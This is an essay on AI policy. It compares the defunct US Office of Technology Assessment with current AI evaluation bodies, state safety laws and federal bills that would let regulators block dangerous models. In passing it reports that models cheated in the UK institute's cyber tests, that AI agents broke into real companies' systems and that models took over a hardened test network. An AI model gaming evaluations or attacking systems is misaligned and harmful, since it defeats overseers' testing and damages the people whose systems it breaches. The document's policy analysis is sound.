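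The statement gives the institute a more definite role in cyber security. Narayan promised to consider whether British cyber-security rules and guidance needed clearer or stronger protections for increasingly autonomous AI, and said the institute would supply evidence and expertise for this. The question is specific and officials have not yet answered it, so outsiders will be able to compare the institute's advice with the rules that emerge.

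Narayan also gave reasons not to be alarmed. All the incidents happened in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. But the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber-security standards. This suggests that the standards were lower than best practice, which is a reason to raise them.

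The government went a little further on 12 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it would explore using a cyber-security bill already under discussion to protect essential services from AI systems that escape human control, and look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. These plans addressed problems that the institute had studied, and it was also helping to work out how to respond to incidents with AI agents. But ministers committed to very little, because they promised only to "explore" and "look at" these measures.

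On the same day, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister called the institute "a brilliant part of the British state". OTA also received plenty of praise from members who then voted to close it. More usefully, Narayan gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards, and that afternoon it published its first view of good practice for AI developers. This takes the institute beyond measuring what models can do and towards recommending what companies should do, a step that OTA mostly avoided.

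### Two institutes get new names

Both governments changed their institutes' names and stated purposes in 2025. In February, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new focus would protect citizens from people who would turn AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and partnered with the Home Office and the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

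The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Its later publications partly support this claim, since it kept testing models for the same cyber and biological dangers. But it also kept studying subjects that sound more like safety or social effects, including whether chatbots misinform voters or flatter their users. The new name may have made the work easier to defend to politicians who associated "safety" with censorship or red tape.

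The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research, as SSTI reported. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Officials objected more to what they feared would follow from the assessments than to the assessments themselves. Industry critics who spoke of "technology arrestment" had made the same complaint about OTA's founders.

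The American centre kept testing models. It and the British institute evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. In the spring of 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Its earlier partnerships continued, but NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, said it had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. The politicians in charge can therefore change what the centre asks of companies.

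### An adviser moves closer to the president

By October 2026, after the White House adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, as set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still emphasises guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with companies.

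That month the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official mentioned coordination problems. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

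The White House presumably wants the officials nearby because it has a use for their work. So the centre may have gained influence with the president but lost much of its value to everyone else. A member of Congress cannot check an unpublished test or find out whether the White House acted on it. Congress voted for OTA in 1972 mainly because it wanted technical advice that did not come through the president. The British institute is also part of the executive, but it publishes its results, so MPs can quote them against the government.

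The administration's testing rules have been similarly hard to examine. A presidential order asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Officials completed a voluntary framework for sharing them in August but had not released it by mid-September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Later that month, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Because of this preference, a worrying test would more likely lead to a private conversation with the company than to a new rule. Such a conversation might work well and quickly, but the public would not know whether it had.

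### Two international reviews and an American refusal

The International AI Safety Report also grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The British institute coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts review published research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well people can manage those risks. They set out disagreements but do not recommend policies. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, which comments on the text but does not control it.

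This review resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change more than the British institute. It involves no testing or special access to models, so it depends on what companies, institutes and academics publish. If a government stops publishing its tests, the review becomes less informative for every other country as well.

The United States took part in the first full report, which the experts had mostly written before President Trump took office, but declined to back the second. Backing it would not have committed the government to any policy, since the report contains no recommendations, but would have made the evidence harder for officials to dispute later.

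American officials objected more openly to the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create a scientific panel on AI with 40 members who serve as individuals. Each year the panel summarises evidence about the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, without prescribing policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's role and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

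António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, saw the panel as a way for countries with little technical capacity to discuss AI on equal terms with others. The American objection is weak if it concerns the panel's formal powers, since it has none over governments. The objection is stronger as a prediction, because scientific panels often precede negotiations, as happened with climate change, and a government that wants no treaty has some reason to oppose the panel.

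The vote of 117 to 2 shows that many governments want such a panel, or at least do not mind having one, but they may not use its reports. The panel's greatest strength is probably its legitimacy, because its members come from every region. However, the United States and China are among the countries that matter most for advanced AI, and only China supported the panel, while the United States rejected it. If American officials ignore its findings, the panel will have little effect on the companies whose models it describes, because most of them are American.

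Governments rarely turn either kind of international review directly into law. The International AI Safety Report has had some indirect influence: an expert group convened by California's governor drew on it in 2025, and state legislators then used the group's work in writing a law on advanced AI. Thomas Petermann expected advice to work this way. The US federal government declined to endorse the report, but such a refusal may matter little, because a state legislature can still use the evidence.

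### What the parliamentary offices add

The older assessment offices also study AI, but they usually address different questions. France's OPECST published a long report on AI in November 2024, written by the deputy Alexandre Sabatou and the senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin. It made 18 recommendations, five of them for the international AI summit that France was about to host. In January 2025 Britain's POST published two briefings on AI in mental healthcare, one on its possible uses and one on ethics and regulation. The Bundestag's TAB assessed ChatGPT in 2023, and its current programme includes new AI projects. Members of the European Parliament can ask STOA to commission outside researchers, and the US Government Accountability Office does similar work for Congress.

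None of these parliamentary offices has a budget or laboratory like the British institute's, and a company has little reason to show an unreleased model to one that cannot test it. The offices are independent of the executive, but they can assess less. POST can tell MPs how a chatbot might affect patients and who would be responsible if it gave bad advice. But MPs depend on an institute that answers to ministers, and on the company agreeing to a test, to learn whether the same company's next model can break into a hospital's network.

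## What does this record suggest for governing advanced AI?

The earlier experience is most relevant to how politicians behave, because elections and party conflict work in much the same way whatever the technology. It is least relevant to access to information, because OTA mostly compared evidence that others had already produced, while much of the evidence on advanced AI is held by a few companies or does not exist until somebody runs a test. Assessments may also become more closely tied to decisions than OTA's ever were. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose safety information, and members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models.

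### Demand from decision-makers

OTA closed partly because too few members of Congress would have missed it. Congress now seems to want help with AI. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" to legislate meaningfully. OTA's founders faced a suspicious industry, but the AI industry is asking for rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI development on 30 November 2026.

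However, a politician can want a law on AI without wanting an assessment of it. A senator who already supports licensing may ask for a study in order to quote it, and lose interest in the assessor if the findings point the other way. Continued funding after several unwelcome assessments would be better evidence that politicians want them, but most AI bodies are too new to have been tested this way.

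The events of 1995 suggest that demand for technology assessment lasts longer when a law depends on it. The majority that closed OTA kept funding the Congressional Budget Office because one of the majority's own new laws depended on that office. Similarly, if a law barred companies from releasing an advanced model without a government test, the government would need an office to do the testing. A revived OTA, as proposed in H.R. 10946, would lack this protection because no law would depend on its reports. But an office that can delay a product worth billions of dollars will face opponents that OTA never had.

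### Timing

Assessors of AI can work quickly if they have prepared. The British institute spent five months building its hardest test network and then tested a new model in four days. Legislators have been slower. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move much more slowly than AI.

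OTA's critics complained that its reports arrived after Congress had voted. With AI, a test of a model may be finished long before any vote, and the model will be out of date by the time Congress acts. Faster assessments will not solve this, but an agency with standing powers could help, because it could act on a finding without a new law.

Another remedy is to slow development of the technology being assessed. Amodei proposed in November that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Germany's TAB completed its study of ChatGPT in 70 days, so a short assessment could fit into that wait, but a full OTA study would take too long.

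Assessors may also need to start work before a model is released. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic consider their companies' strongest unreleased models too dangerous to sell. A company can use such a model for its own research without ever selling it, and an assessment that starts at release would miss any harm from that use.

Laws can go out of date as well. An article in Lawfare warns that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not cover later models. Legislators could set the law's aim and let an agency update the definitions and tests. That would keep the law current but move part of the decision from elected members to officials.

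### Access to information

OTA could demand data from executive agencies and subpoena documents from others, but it could not run test facilities. That limit mattered little for the polygraph study, because psychologists had already done the experiments and published many of them. With a new AI model, the developer may be the only one to have done any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers' information about their products remains largely proprietary and commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share their risk assessments.

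Under the 1972 Act, the board of a reopened OTA could in principle subpoena an AI company's test results, but these would cover only what the company had chosen to test. To learn whether a model can break into a hospital's network, testers have to let it try on a realistic copy of the network. This takes access to the model, a lot of computing power and often a version without its usual safeguards. The Act bars OTA from operating test facilities, so it probably could not run such a test itself.

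Companies also have reasons not to look too hard for risks in their own systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes ordinary legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later use the document in court. A company that tests carefully and records a problem can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that never checked. The paper calls for laws that require every developer to document risks, so that careful developers are not at a disadvantage.

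Voluntary access to AI companies has grown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators should learn far more than OTA could have through a subpoena. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement. In a joint letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

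Independence is hard to secure when companies pay for the audit, train the experts or lobby the people who will read the results. The White House wants leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. England's NICE deals with a similar problem by having independent academics check the evidence that drug companies submit. An AI regulator could likewise choose the auditor and bill the company.

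Companies do not necessarily dominate the public evidence that officials receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to US agencies considering AI policy. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often.

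Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use these comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. But the study could not cover private lobbying or measure what companies left out. A firm that cites few sources may have little evidence or may be withholding its best evidence.

### Values

OTA usually listed options and, at least in principle, left the value judgements to Congress. AI assessors can similarly measure what a model can do and leave politicians to decide how much risk to accept. But politicians have mostly not decided. British MPs complained in November that their country had no agreed thresholds, and companies have written their own. An assessor may correctly report that a model has reached a company's "Critical" level, but the company decided what counted as critical.

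The choice of what to test also involves values. Casper and colleagues note that some effects are much easier to measure than others. An assessor can count how often a model breaks into a network, but it is harder to find out whether millions of people trust one another less after a year of talking to chatbots. A body that mainly runs tests will tend to produce evidence about the harms that are easy to measure, and governments may then conclude that these are the only serious ones. The older parliamentary offices could help correct this, because they already study effects on patients, workers and schools.

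A neutral assessor may be especially useful in Washington, but will have trouble convincing both parties. Tran and colleagues cite research by Furnas and others on congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each party, which found that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers they cited were cited by both sides. To address this division, OTA put members of both parties on its board and experts with opposing views on its panels. Both measures could work for AI too, though it would be hard to find an expert on the newest models who has no ties to the companies that make them.

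### The state laws

Congress could ignore any OTA report without breaking a rule, whereas the new state laws put duties on AI companies. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

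In a safety framework, a company explains how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing the framework makes it harder for the company to change its standards later. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that can attack well-defended networks until it has added certain safeguards. If a test then shows that the model can do this, outsiders know what the company is supposed to do next. The state can learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong anyway, and an auditor can check whether the company kept its promises.

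None of these duties allows a state official to stop a release. The company still chooses the thresholds, and an audit that only checks compliance will not reveal that a threshold was too lax. The penalties are also modest. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The laws will probably do more to improve the evidence available to assessors than to constrain what companies do with a dangerous model.

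### Three ways to block a model

The federal proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
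|---|---|---|---|
| **Led by** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Main control** | Power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, and power to block a model that looks too dangerous |

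An important difference between these laws is what happens if the assessors are late or cannot agree. Under the MONITOR Act, a company cannot release its model without approval, so delay costs it money and it will press the regulator to hurry. Under a law that only lets the government step in, the company can release its model unless somebody stops it, so a late assessment may have no more effect than an OTA report that missed the vote.

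The SAFE AI Act has the strongest link between evidence and action. Evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Some delay is hard to avoid because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards, but critics complained that OTA's studies took about 18 months too.

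A power to block models can also be too narrow to use. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would require the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Assessors can rarely prove that harm is imminent. They can more often show that a model is able to cause it, and a law that ignores such evidence leaves them little influence.

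Requiring officials to consider evidence may not achieve much either. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Some of those comments may have supported the draft or been wrong. But Love argues that agencies also cite comments to protect themselves in court, much as they lengthen environmental reviews for that reason.

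### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November plan called for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

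The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, would spend 0.03 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

Amodei had answered the same charge in August, after Sacks made it about Anthropic's earlier proposals. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), he said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Under New York's threshold, the $100 million company would pay nothing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, objects that exemptions do not protect companies that grow quickly.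 Its *What Counts as an AI Startup* mentions a company that reached $500 million in annualised revenue after about 15 months with few employees. In the example above, that company would suddenly have to spend 4 per cent of its revenue on compliance.

The more a law exempts small developers to meet Sacks's objection, the less it can do about smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially ones that people can download and alter.

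The details of the November plan give some evidence against capture. Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company seeking a lenient law would normally want the opposite. But the draft that leaked in October would have overridden some state laws, so it matters which version Anthropic's lobbyists support. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Slowing everyone down could help the leader stay ahead, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

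Companies that understand the technology will have useful things to say about the rules, whatever their motives, but they may settle the parts they care about and leave the rest vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this pattern in a proposal from OpenAI. The proposal explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or build institutions to assess the risks.

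### Should governments wait for better evidence?

People who want to wait argue that a mistaken rule could do lasting damage, and that many predictions about AI rest on little data. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote in 2024 that there was no past data to calibrate estimates of catastrophic risk. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood how much more risk AI posed than other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors were more moderate and asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies.

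Casper and colleagues reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on some use, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, such as a duty to report accidents. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a reporting duty sooner, because the reports will help people find out whether they need a ban.

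Suppose there is a one in 50 chance each year that a type of model causes $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $20 million. A reporting rule that costs $5 million and prevents half the loss saves $10 million, so it is worth having, but a ban that costs $500 million in lost benefits is not. If the possible damage is $50 billion, the expected loss rises to $1 billion and the ban becomes worthwhile. The decision on the ban therefore depends on which damage estimate is right. The reporting rule makes sense under either estimate and may help to show which is right.

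The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested that regulation of the most advanced AI should, at least for now, mainly help society reduce its uncertainty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on the history of tobacco companies, which campaigned to discredit the finding that smoking was harmful even though their own research confirmed it. The comparison is imperfect because leading AI companies openly warn about their products, but a company that warns about AI in general can still keep quiet about a particular failure.

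Process rules also have drawbacks. Companies may fill in forms that nobody reads, and critics fear that reporting duties will lead to tougher rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Mayntz would probably have found that too optimistic, since politicians also use information to justify what they already wanted. Even so, they seem unlikely to make better decisions with less information.

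Evidence of the dangers has also grown since most of these arguments appeared. In 2024 opponents of a California bill could say that the dangers were hypothetical. By late 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and government testers had watched models take over a hardened network. It would now be unreasonable to ask for more proof that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks before requiring tests and incident reports. The case for waiting is stronger where the harm is less certain or the proposed rule would be hard to reverse.

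### Is AI too different for the comparison?

There are reasons to doubt that OTA's history helps much in designing institutions for AI. AI could become several times more capable while a report on it is being printed, which did not happen with the missile defence, polygraphs and government computers that OTA studied. Models have also cheated in the British institute's cyber tests, whereas a polygraph does not behave differently when it is examined. If a mistake with AI could be impossible to undo, governments cannot rely on the trial and error that Mayntz thought was sometimes wiser than prediction.

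OTA also served a different purpose, which was to inform legislators who were deciding what to fund or regulate. A body that decides whether a model may go on sale is closer to a licensing authority, so its designers may learn more from how medicines or aviation are regulated. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

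These are good reasons not to copy OTA's procedures. An office with a two-year study cycle and no laboratory would be badly suited to testing AI models. But aviation is also an imperfect guide. Engineers broadly agree on what it means for an aircraft to be safe, and an airliner does not usually gain new abilities when a customer connects it to other software.

The political lessons depend much less on the technology. A senator in 2026 has the same reasons as one in 1984 to attack the methods behind an unwelcome finding, and a president has the same reasons to want advisers close at hand. Those reasons may be stronger for AI, because far more money is at stake. Designers could therefore learn how to run the tests from aviation or medicine, and learn from OTA's history what may happen when a test embarrasses someone powerful.
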